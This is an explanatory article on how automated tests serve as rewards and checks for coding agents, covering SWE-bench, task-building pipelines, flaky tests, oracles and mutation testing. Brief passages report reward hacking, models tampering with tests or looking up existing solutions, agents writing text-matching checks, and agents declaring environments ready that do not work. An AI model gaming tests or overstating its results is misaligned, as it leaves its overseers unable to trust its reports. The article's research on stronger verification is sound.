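# Automated tests and verifiable rewards for coding agents: what checking requires, and why new projects without tests are hard to check

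## What are coding agents, automated tests and verifiable rewards?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back on a software task. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text and code by training on a great deal of both. An automated test is a small program that runs the software on a chosen input and passes or fails depending on the result. Programmers wrote these tests long before agents existed, largely to notice when a change to one part of a program broke another. Tests suit agents well because a machine can run them on an agent's work without anyone reading the code, and the companies that train agents can use the result as a training score.

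But someone has to have written the tests. A library that has been used for years often has hundreds of them, while a program that exists only as a one-paragraph description has none and also lacks most of what the score depends on.

### From the instruction to the final report

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. The user types an instruction, and a layer of ordinary software around the model (the "harness") combines it with a list of tools the model may use, such as one that runs a command on the computer. The model then produces either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the model's input, and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool request,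 such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The main product is usually the code that the agent has changed on disk in the meantime.

The agent's steps in those rounds depend on the job. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, uses the example instruction "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic sorts these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verifying is easy in this example because the tests already exist and the instruction refers to them.

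The closing message often includes a completion claim, a statement that the work is done or that it works. In Bolin's loop, the message ends the turn and returns control to the user, and nothing in the loop requires the claim to be true. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes what ordinarily happens next, using the example of a user who has asked for a "like" button. After the agent has edited the code and run the tests, the user checks the button by hand and writes the next instruction.

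### Two tasks

Suppose an established Python library for reading dates has a function, `parse_date`, with an option, `day_first`, for countries that write the day before the month. A user files an issue (a bug report or feature request on the project's page) saying that the function ignores the option and reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent's task is to fix the bug.

The library lives in a repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* defines as the place that stores a project's code, its other files and the revision history of each. The agent's fix is a patch, a file that specifies which lines of the code to change. A patch can be tiny compared with the codebase it changes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real tasks of this kind in *SWE-bench*, and the human-written fixes changed about 33 lines on average, in codebases averaging 438,000 lines.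 To get a patch into the library, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, other people can then comment on it line by line, automated checks such as tests can run against it, and somebody merges it once the reviews and required checks are satisfied. Agents can also open pull requests. OpenAI launched Codex in 2025 as a tool that, among other things, proposes them for people to review (*Introducing Codex*).

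The other task starts from an empty folder and one paragraph:

> I want a web app for tracking what my partner and I spend. We should each be able to log in, add an expense with a category, and see the total for the month. Some expenses are shared, so it should show who owes whom. It has to work on a phone.

In what programmers call a greenfield task, an agent builds new software from a description, with no existing code or tests. The agent picks the programming language, database, page layouts and function names. For an expense app, it might deliver a few thousand lines of code and a message that the app is ready.

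### A test, written out

For the date library, a test of the missing behaviour takes a few lines:

```python
from datetime import date
from datelib import parse_date

def test_day_first():
    result = parse_date("03/04/2026", day_first=True)
    assert result == date(2026, 4, 3)
```

The first two lines fetch what the test needs. The function then calls `parse_date` on one input and compares the answer with 3 April 2026. The word `assert` means "fail unless the following is true". Many Python projects use a program called pytest, which finds the functions whose names begin with `test_`, runs them and prints a report. When a test fails, the report includes the values that did not match. In the example in pytest's *Get Started*, a function returns 4 where the test requires 5, so the report contains the line `assert 4 == 5`. With the unrepaired date library, the report would show 4 March where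 the test requires 3 April.

pytest's *Anatomy of a test* divides a test into four steps: arrange the situation, act, assert something about the result, and clean up. The date test has almost nothing to arrange and nothing to clean up, because `parse_date` takes some text and returns a date. The expense app would demand more. Before a test could check who owes whom, it would have to start the server, create two users and enter some expenses in the database, and afterwards it would have to remove them so that the next test didn't trip over them.

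Tests for real bugs can be as short as the invented one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a test from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A SymPy function had crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test is a single assertion that the function returns the right expression.

`test_day_first` fails on the current library and passes once the bug is fixed correctly, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The library's test suite, its whole collection of tests, will also contain many tests unrelated to the bug. One might check that 2026-04-03 still comes back as 3 April. That test passes before the change and should pass after it, so it is a pass-to-pass test, and it is used to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In the SWE-bench collection, a typical task has far more pass-to-pass tests than fail-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues report a median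 of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task, while 60% of the tasks have just one fail-to-pass test.

People who use tests to score an agent normally hide the tests from it, because otherwise it could read the expected answers and write code that produces only those. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 training tasks, each with a written statement, a self-contained copy of the software environment, and tests that stay outside that environment until grading.

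### Specifications, verifiers and rewards

A specification is a statement of what the software should do. For the date bug it consists of the issue text plus whatever the library's documentation says about `day_first`. For the expense app it is the one paragraph, and the paragraph leaves a good deal open. (If one partner enters a shared expense of €10.01, who owes the odd cent?)

A verifier is any procedure that scores an agent's work, such as a test suite, a human reviewer, or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output). No verifier directly measures what the person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that a verifier is only ever a proxy for human intent, and that people often can't state their intent in full until they see a result that violates it.

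Verifiers matter for training because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. The score is the reward. A verifiable reward is one that a fixed check computes. As *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the idea, the check in mathematics may compare the model's answer with a known one, and in programming it may run a test suite; either way the reward is 1 or 0. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, write the version for coding agents as a product. If there are $m$ tests, and $o_t(s)$ is 1 when the final code $s$ passes test $t$ and 0 when it fails, then

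$$R(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(s).$$

Because the test scores are multiplied together, a single failed test makes the reward zero. A patch that passes 120 of 121 tests gets the same reward as one that deletes the library.

I think most programmers would agree that "verifiable" is slightly too strong a word for these rewards, because the check shows only that the tests passed.

 That can come apart from correct work in either direction.

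A false positive is incorrect work that the verifier accepts. For example, the agent's patch might swap day and month when the text contains slashes but not when it contains hyphens. `test_day_first` would pass, but the code would still return 4 March for 03-04-2026. A false negative is correct work that the verifier rejects. OpenAI gives a real case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue described a function that ignored one of its options. The hidden test passed only if the function gave a warning, in one exact wording, that the option was obsolete. The library's developers had settled on that warning in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that only made the option work would have failed the test.

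### History

Test results were used as a training signal before coding agents were in common use. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues had a model write short programs for self-contained problems and ran each program against its tests. The reward was −1.0 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. In 2023, the SWE-bench benchmark extended test scoring to whole repositories. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that came with a usable fail-to-pass test. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers screen the collection and released 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark, but OpenAI later abandoned it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*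 (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. It found that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken, as it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

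In mid-2024, raw test results were not yet the obvious reward for training coding models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had pass/fail results for its programming problems, but some problems had too few tests for the results to be trusted. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), it therefore trained a second model to predict the results and used the predictions as the reward, which worked better than the raw results in its own trials. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" that November and applied the method to mathematics and to following precise instructions. By December, DeepSeek was using test cases directly for programming puzzles, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called fixed rules "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) dropped learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they invited reward hacking, which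 means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits R1's success with making rule-based rewards prominent. Having too few tests remained a concern, and rule-based rewards proved open to manipulation by agents, as the Qwen Team found when stronger models tampered with tests and looked up existing solutions.

Test results are now a standard reward for coding agents. Xu and colleagues describe the all-or-nothing version as the standard recipe, and the Qwen Team says a test suite's pass/fail signal is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for tasks built from GitHub pull requests. The date bug is one of these tasks, but the expense app is not, because it has no pull request to build from.

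## What must be in place before a test can exist and run?

The test `test_day_first` is five lines long, but it works only because the date library already has a good deal around it. A user has stated what the option should do, there is a function called `parse_date` for the test to call, and Python and the library's other requirements install without trouble. The expense app has none of that when the agent starts. Seven conditions have to hold, and the test fails in a different way when each is missing:

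1. Somebody has stated the wanted behaviour. Otherwise the person writing the test has to guess it, and the agent, which can't see the test, has to make the same guess.
2. The software has an interface that the test can call, such as a function or a command with a fixed name. If the agent calls its function `read_date`, the test crashes on its import line and correct code scores zero.
3. Something tells the test which result is right. Without it, the test can run the code but has nothing to compare the answer with.
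4. The software builds in an environment that other people can reproduce. If a required library is missing, every test fails whatever the agent wrote.
5. The verdict is the same on every run of the same code. Otherwise the score is partly luck.
6. The test fails on wrong work and passes on right work. A test that already passes on the unrepaired library rewards an agent for doing nothing.
7. The agent cannot alter the check. If it can edit `test_day_first`, it can delete the assertion.

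### A stated behaviour and something to call

Even established projects often don't specify clearly what the code should do. When OpenAI's programmers screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024, they flagged 38.3% for an underspecified problem statement. The Qwen Team's examples of bad tasks in *The Verification Horizon* include instructions only a few words long and others that refer to a private Slack discussion.

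Documentation doesn't necessarily fill the gap. For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to write tests for open-source programs from a description alone, but the developers' documentation left out far too much. They had a coding agent write new specifications from the programs' existing tests, then revised the text wherever it had caused a failure. The finished specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words, compared with about 50 for the expense app paragraph. Some specifications were also too detailed. Twenty required an error message that named the exact line of source code where the original program crashed, and the team had to remove that requirement.

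The interface is easier to overlook because an existing library already has one. `parse_date` had its name before anyone reported the bug. For a new program, somebody has to specify at least the outermost layer of the interface in advance. In TestSuiteBench, the agent may write the program in any way, as long as a script called `build.sh` produces a file called `executable`. The tests only run that file on inputs and check its outputs. The task statements in CodeMidas, by Ye and colleagues, similarly list the public functions or commands that must exist and leave internal helpers and algorithms to the agent. If a test depends on a private name inside the original code, Ye and colleagues replace it with a check on behaviour, and they reject the task if they can't.

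### Where the expected answer comes from

A test oracle is whatever determines the correct result for a test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. In the date test, the oracle is a person who read the issue and worked out that the answer should be 3 April.

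Sometimes nobody can tell whether a program's output is correct. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs that people write because they don't know the answer, and programs that produce more output than anyone could check. A simulation of a new aircraft wing would be an example of the first kind. Weyuker also counted a program as non-testable if someone could work out the right output in principle but doing so would take unreasonable effort. Her remedies included having a second program written independently and comparing the outputs, and running the program on simple cases with known answers and hoping that the hard cases behave the same way.

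Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal specification, such as a mathematical model or a contract (conditions that must hold before and after a function runs). A derived oracle comes from other existing material, such as the documentation of `day_first`, an earlier version of the program or a competing program. It can also come from a relation between the program's own outputs. For example, `parse_date("03/04/2026", day_first=True)` and `parse_date("04/03/2026")` should return the same date. Checking such relations, called metamorphic testing, would catch the `day_first` bug without anyone working out that the answer is 3 April, but it would also pass a function that returned 1 January 2000 for every input.

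An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program being tested, because some behaviour, such as a crash, is almost always wrong. When none of these oracles is adequate, Barr and colleagues regard the human as the final source, since a person may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. In the expense app, a test can detect a crash without any knowledge of the app's rules, but only the couple can decide who owes the odd cent.

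### From a merged pull request to a scored task

A merged pull request meets several of these conditions at once: it provides an issue that describes the behaviour, an interface, tests with expected answers, and a fix that the maintainers accepted. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from such pull requests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the work across many programming languages and produced 807,693 tasks.

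Suppose the date library's maintainers have fixed `day_first` in a pull request that links to the issue and changes two files, `parser.py` and `test_parser.py`. The pipeline first has to select that pull request. Chen and colleagues began with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They discarded those that had no tests or changed too many files or lines, and favoured those linked to an issue, which left about a million.

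A language model then splits the change into a fix patch, which repairs the software, and a test patch, which changes the tests. Here the test patch adds `test_day_first`, and the fix patch might look like this:

```diff
-    month, day, year = text.split("/")
+    first, second, year = text.split("/")
+    day, month = (first, second) if day_first else (second, first)
```

Next, the pipeline restores the library to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch, so the library contains both the bug and a test for it.

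An agent now has to get this old version running in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. Anyone can start the container afresh from a saved image. For the date library, the agent would install a suitable version of Python, pytest and whatever packages the library needed at the time. It also writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, that runs the relevant tests and ends with zero if they pass or any other number if they fail. Because the pipeline uses only that number, it can treat Python and Rust projects the same way. If the agent finds no simple way to start the maintainers' tests, it may write one of its own.

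Finally, the pipeline runs the script without the fix patch, when it must fail, and again with the patch, when it must pass. If either run gives the wrong result, the agent sees the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On pull requests that Chen and colleagues had held back for testing, this repeated checking raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

SWE-bench keeps the results test by test, and that is how a test becomes fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass. For the date library, the record might read:

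| Test | Old code | With the fix patch | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_day_first` | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |
| `test_iso_date` | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| `test_online_time_zone` | fails | fails | none |

The last test might fail both times because it needs a website that the container can't reach. It can't distinguish good patches from bad ones, so it isn't used for scoring. After an agent attempts the task, the grader runs both groups of scoring tests on the agent's version of the code.

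Failing before the fix and passing after it is a weaker requirement than it looks. The following script meets it:

```bash
grep -q "if day_first" datelib/parser.py
```

The command searches the source file for text that appears only in the maintainers' fix, and it never parses a date. It would accept broken code that contained that text and reject a correct fix written differently. Chen and colleagues found that agents do write scripts like this, so they use a language model to inspect each script and reject any that merely match text. In their benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that told the two versions apart for 85.0% of the requests, but only 77.8% had one that also passed the inspection.

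*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) adds further checks to its plan for program-repair tasks. After confirming that the tests pass on the fixed version, an agent removes the fix and confirms that they fail without it. The task must also accept the known fix and reject an empty patch. The system built 198 instances across four kinds of software-engineering task. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each instance with its source, specification and expected outcome, and found that 180 met all the criteria. Codex, given the same specifications, delivered 200 instances, of which 10 met all the criteria. Most of the BenchMeUp instances ran from start to finish, including some of the invalid ones, so a successful run is not enough to show that a task is the intended one.

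### Building a task from code alone

All of these checks use two versions of the software, the old one and the maintainers' fix, but an agent will usually submit code that differs from both. CodeMidas tries to address this, and it also doesn't need the pull request.

It starts from working code. For the date library, an agent would pick `parse_date`, delete the central part of the function, and adjust the remaining code so that the library still made sense as a starting point. The deleted code becomes the reference implementation. Another part of the pipeline runs the original function on many inputs and records the results as the expected answers. This derived oracle carries over mistakes. If the original function mishandles 29 February, the recorded answer will be wrong too, unless a reviewer notices that it conflicts with the task statement. The tests are supposed to leave open whatever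 the statement leaves open. For example, they might require a particular type of error without specifying the wording of its message.

Ye and colleagues then run each task's tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two that contain the incomplete code and pass in the four that contain the reference implementation. Next, a coding agent attempts the task four times, and a second agent reads each submission and judges whether it satisfies the task statement. If the second agent finds that the tests accepted incorrect work or rejected correct work, Ye and colleagues drop the task. This review covers solutions that the original programmers never thought of, but it relies on a language model's judgment.

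They also have a strong model try every task several times, and they keep only the tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A task the model never solves may be difficult, or its statement may omit something the tests require, and the scores alone don't show which. The Qwen Team found that low-quality tasks were much more common among those that one of its models never solved. This gives the filter some support, though it presumably removes good hard tasks too.

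The filtering seems to be worth the lost tasks. In experiments, training on 3,000 randomly chosen filtered tasks gave better results on three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned and filtered.

### How often does automatic building succeed?

Building an old version of somebody else's software is hard because a project rarely lists everything it needs in one place. Some requirements appear only when the software runs. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which installing a package exposes a missing compiler, installing the compiler exposes a missing system library, and the tests, once loaded, need a database or some other service. A package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. Python code that contains `import docx` may need a package called `python-docx`, and in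 one of the paper's examples an automatic tool installed the wrong package.

Setup can also be slow. Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, followed an agent as it set up frostdb, a database written in Go. The agent took 19.3 minutes to discover that Go was missing from the container, and another 9.1 minutes to try again with Go installed. Shi and colleagues built a system that tries several setups in parallel and prepares repairs for predicted failures.

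Several teams have measured success rates, and each row of the table gives the best result. The three rates from 2025 are for ExecutionAgent, an agent that sets up projects and runs their tests, and EnvBench, a benchmark for environment setup. *Vibenix* (2026), a paper on automatic software packaging, reports all three.

| Measurement | Software to set up | What counts as success | Success rate |
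|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent (2025) | 50 projects in various languages | The test suite runs | 66% |
| EnvBench (2025) | 329 Python repositories | The repository is ready for use | 6.69% |
| EnvBench (2025) | 665 repositories in Java and related languages | The repository is ready for use | 29.47% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 320 pull requests in many languages | A script runs the code, fails before the fix and passes after it | 78.4% |
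| Shi and colleagues (2026) | 334 tasks in nine languages | The issue's tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 58.4% |
| Pan and colleagues (2026) | 200 Python repositories | The environment builds | 81.0% |

The table doesn't show a trend, because both the projects and the definitions of success differ. Pan and colleagues favoured repositories that an agent could not set up within ten steps, which makes their set hard. But they also needed a reliable count of each repository's tests from a successful setup, so their set excludes repositories that nobody could build. Their system reached only 59.3% on another measure, setup success. Ye (2026) points out in *HerAgent* that researchers often accept weak signs of success, such as installed packages, that don't show the project can run.

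Success depends a good deal on the programming language. The model that Chen and colleagues trained succeeded 85.4% of the time in Python and 57.5% in C and C++. Shi and colleagues also found C++, Java and Rust hard for every method they tried. Go has one standard set of build tools, whereas C projects use several competing ones and often depend on system libraries that aren't listed anywhere in the project.

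Agents also overestimate their own success. In the best run by Shi and colleagues, the agent declared 74.9% of the environments ready, but 58.4% worked. RepoLaunch, an older tool used with a different model, declared 63.8% ready, but 14.7% worked.

In large-scale production, Chen and colleagues built valid environments for 75.9% of the pull requests they selected, but they had already filtered out about 97% of the pull requests they began with. The tasks available for training come from the part of GitHub where people wrote tests and a machine could get them to run.

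### Getting the same verdict twice

A flaky test is a test whose result varies between runs of the same code. The date library could easily have one:

```python
def test_today():
    assert parse_date("today") == date.today()
```

If midnight passes between the two calls, the test fails even though nothing is wrong with the library. Other flaky tests depend on random numbers, the order in which parallel tasks finish, or a website that is sometimes slow.

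Reading a test's code often won't reveal that it is flaky, because the cause lies in the environment. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined three tools that predict flakiness from a test's code and attributed their high scores largely to shortcuts in the data. The study also used the logs of projects that run their tests automatically to collect 86 end-to-end tests (tests that exercise a whole application) that had both passed and failed on the same version of the software.

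How common the problem is depends heavily on which tests are examined. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran 1,929 old evaluations of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each under normal conditions. Only two gave mixed results, and both came from the same task. That is very low, but these tasks had already been through years of use and a human screening. Tests that an agent has just written may give mixed results more often. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program to look for suspicious patterns in tests from open-source projects and reported an average candidate rate of 0.435 for agents' tests and 0.301 for people's. Agents were more careless with random values and files on disk. These are only candidates, since a suspicious test may still be stable.

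Small rates of flakiness add up when one failed test makes the whole reward zero. If each of $m$ tests fails by chance with probability $p$, independently of the others, then correct work receives its reward with probability

$$(1-p)^m.$$

If each of 121 tests fails by chance in one run out of a thousand, correct work loses its reward about 11% of the time. Repeated runs help to find unstable tests, but they can miss tests that rarely fail. A test that fails one run in ten has about a 66% chance of passing all four of the reference runs in CodeMidas.

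TestSuiteBench shows that large, existing test suites can need filtering before use. Egashira and colleagues started with 200 programs that already had such suites. They ran each program's tests with two processor cores, 60 GB of memory and a one-hour limit, and removed the tests that failed. They then ran the tests without network access and excluded suites that needed the internet. They also removed any test that later failed on the reference program, treating it as flaky. This left 165 programs, with test suites on average 5.7% smaller than before.

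A verdict can also change when the test's environment changes. Ding and colleagues got results that consistently differed from the recorded ones in 23 of the 1,929 evaluations (1.19%). Nine of these needed a web address that the new containers couldn't reach, and seven followed a revision to the list of required tests. The other seven differences were unexplained and did not recur on a second computer. Rebuilding the container images changed 16 verdicts (0.83%). The same agent still ranked first, but it had led by 13 tasks, and a closer ranking might have changed.

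Even rare errors matter in training because it uses so many verdicts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks, on coding and other tasks. If one verdict in a thousand were wrong, about 100,000 attempts would receive the wrong reward.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to keep the tests somewhere else until grading, as CodeMidas does. For the self-improving agent whose evaluations Ding and colleagues re-ran, the system instead removed the agent's changes to test files before grading a patch.

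The answer must also be hidden from the agent. The date library's revision history may contain the maintainers' fix, and a newer copy of the library that includes it may be among the installed packages. The Qwen Team deletes every commit (saved change) made after the original pull request and switches off the network for tasks that don't need it. Ye and colleagues remove compiled files, cached copies and the original tests, then assign an agent solely to try to recover the solution without doing the work. If it succeeds and a review confirms the leak, they reject the task.

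Closing the network causes problems for software that downloads packages while its tests run. A grader can store those packages in advance, but someone has to choose them. Ding and colleagues tried storing only the packages that the maintainers' fix needed. With these packages, the grader accepted that fix on all 11 tasks they had chosen, but rejected 6 of 15 other patches that the official tests had accepted. On one task, patches from three different models each used a version of a small library that the maintainers' fix had not needed. All six rejected patches passed once the grader supplied the packages they used.

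Ding and colleagues picked those tasks because they expected problems, so 6 in 15 can't be used to estimate the general rate. They also tested 59 accepted patches that SWE-bench Pro's ordinary offline setting could have affected, and none were rejected under that setting. With so few patches, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

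## When every test passes, how likely is the work to be right?

A patch for the date bug can pass every test in the library and still be wrong, like the one that worked for slashes but not for hyphens. The tests check only particular inputs, so passing them is not direct evidence that the patch works on other inputs.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1969) illustrates how many cases tests can leave unchecked. A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The practical alternative was what Dijkstra called "testing by sampling", and he concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Larger programs are also less likely to be entirely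 right. If a program has 100 components and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 37% chance of being right.

Tests can, however, prove a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs and they try all of them, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A computer could write out each of the 73,049 dates from 1900 to 2099 with slashes, pass the text to `parse_date`, and check that the same date came back. If every date matched, `parse_date` would be proved correct for those inputs, but not for dates written with hyphens or for text that isn't a date.

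A cleverer checking program can't remove the limit in general. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Correctness is a property of behaviour that only some programs have, so no checker can decide it for every program, though people can still prove that a particular program is correct.

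### A pass as evidence

A pass can still make it more likely that the work is right. Let $p$ be the chance that the work is correct before anyone runs the tests, $s$ the chance that correct work passes, and $f$ the chance that incorrect work passes. Out of all attempts, a share $ps$ is correct and passes, and a share $(1-p)f$ is incorrect and passes. The chance that passing work is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

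$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose, for example, that an agent writes 1,000 patches and half of them are correct ($p = 0.5$). If $s = 0.95$, then 475 of the 500 correct patches pass. If $f = 0.2$, then 100 of the 500 incorrect patches also pass. About 83% of the 575 passing patches are therefore correct. If better tests reduce $f$ to 0.05, only 25 incorrect patches pass, and the figure rises to 95%.

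The answer also depends on how good the agent is. The next table keeps $s$ at 0.95 and includes the chance that a patch is correct even though it failed.

| Chance correct beforehand ($p$) | After a pass, $f = 0.2$ | After a pass, $f = 0.05$ | After a fail, $f = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Most of a weak agent's patches that pass the weaker tests are wrong. A strong agent produces so few incorrect patches that correct ones, mistakenly rejected by the tests, make up more than a third of its failures.

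It can help to write the same formula in odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being incorrect:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by $s/f$, which is 4.75 in the first example and 19 in the second. If correct and incorrect work are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the work is correct, however many tests there are. If $s$ falls from 0.95 to 0.6 in the first example, the chance that passing work is correct drops only from 83% to 75%, but the chance that failing work is correct rises from 6% to 33%.

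The value of $f$ depends on both the tests and the kind of mistakes the agent makes. Almost any test will catch code that crashes on every input, but the same tests may miss a patch that goes wrong only for passwords made of digits. An agent that has learned to game its tests could raise $f$ further.

### Coverage and mutants

Since nobody knows $f$ for a new piece of work, programmers use substitutes that they can measure. The commonest is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Suppose the repaired function looks like this:

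```python
def parse_date(text, day_first=False):
    first, second, year = text.split("/")
    day, month = (first, second) if day_first else (second, first)
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

and that its only test is this one:

```python
def test_may():
    assert parse_date("05/05/2026") == date(2026, 5, 5)
    assert parse_date("05/05/2026", day_first=True) == date(2026, 5, 5)
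```

The test runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. It also calls the function with the option off and on, which gives full branch coverage, a stricter measure that counts each outcome of a condition separately. But the day and the month are both 5, so swapping them makes no difference, and the test would have passed on the library before anyone fixed the bug. Deleting the two `assert`s and keeping the calls would weaken the test further without changing its coverage.

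Mutation testing addresses this by planting faults on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the working program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Here are four mutants of `parse_date`:

| Change to the code | Does `test_may` fail? | Does `test_day_first` fail? |
|---|---|---|
| `if day_first` becomes `if not day_first` | no | yes |
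| `split("/")` becomes `split("-")` | yes | yes |
| `int(year)` becomes `int(year) + 1` | yes | yes |
| The option is on by default | no | no |

`test_may` has a mutation score of 50%, and `test_day_first` scores 75% with a single assertion. Another test could catch the last mutant by checking that 03/04/2026 means 4 March when the option is unset.

Even a high mutation score has limits. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and someone has to identify and exclude them. The tool can also only change code that exists. `parse_date` has no code for dates with hyphens, so a suite could catch every mutant without revealing that the feature is missing.

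Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, compared these measures on programs written by language models. They had built a very large set of tests for HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems, and wanted a smaller set that was nearly as good. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the problems on the original tests and 76.2% on the very large set. When they kept just enough tests to preserve branch coverage, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so most of the wrong programs that the very large set had caught now passed. Keeping enough tests to catch the same mutants lowered the score to 82.9%. Choosing tests that had caught wrong programs by other models worked best, at 78.7%. For three of the smaller models, however, coverage worked slightly better than mutants. Real mistakes seem to be a better guide than either measure, but nobody has a collection of them for a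 new program.

### Incorrect work that passes

The very large set of tests came from a system called EvalPlus. HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem, and Liu and colleagues suspected that this was too few. For example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to return a sorted list of the elements two lists had in common. Its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which doesn't keep the order, but the function happened to pass the original tests anyway.

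For each problem, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the reference solution and asked for about 30 difficult inputs. It then altered these to make around 1,000 more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, and compared each model's output with the reference solution's. This raised the average to 764 tests per problem. As a rough calculation of how much so many tests can help, if a wrong program fails on 1% of inputs and test inputs are chosen at random, it passes 10 tests about 90% of the time and 764 tests about once in 2,000.

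Nearly every score fell across 26 models, with the largest drops between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. The ranking also changed, as two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had detected.

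The tests in SWE-bench also miss mistakes, even though they come from real projects with more careful maintainers. HumanEval's problems, by comparison, are single functions. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the maintainers had changed in the original pull request. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

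In one of these cases, an agent changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes user session data. The patch passed the selected tests, but Django's existing function for decoding older sessions could no longer read the encoded data. A test in another file caught the problem.

Running more of the existing tests can't catch a mistake that none of them covers. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the maintainers' patch for the same issue. It finds functions that the patches affect, then prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on each version to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the maintainers' patches.

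In one example, the algebra library SymPy wrongly rejected certain points as having imaginary coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The maintainers corrected how SymPy recognised imaginary numbers. An agent instead skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off, which removed the valid errors along with the false ones. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the maintainers' version rejected it.

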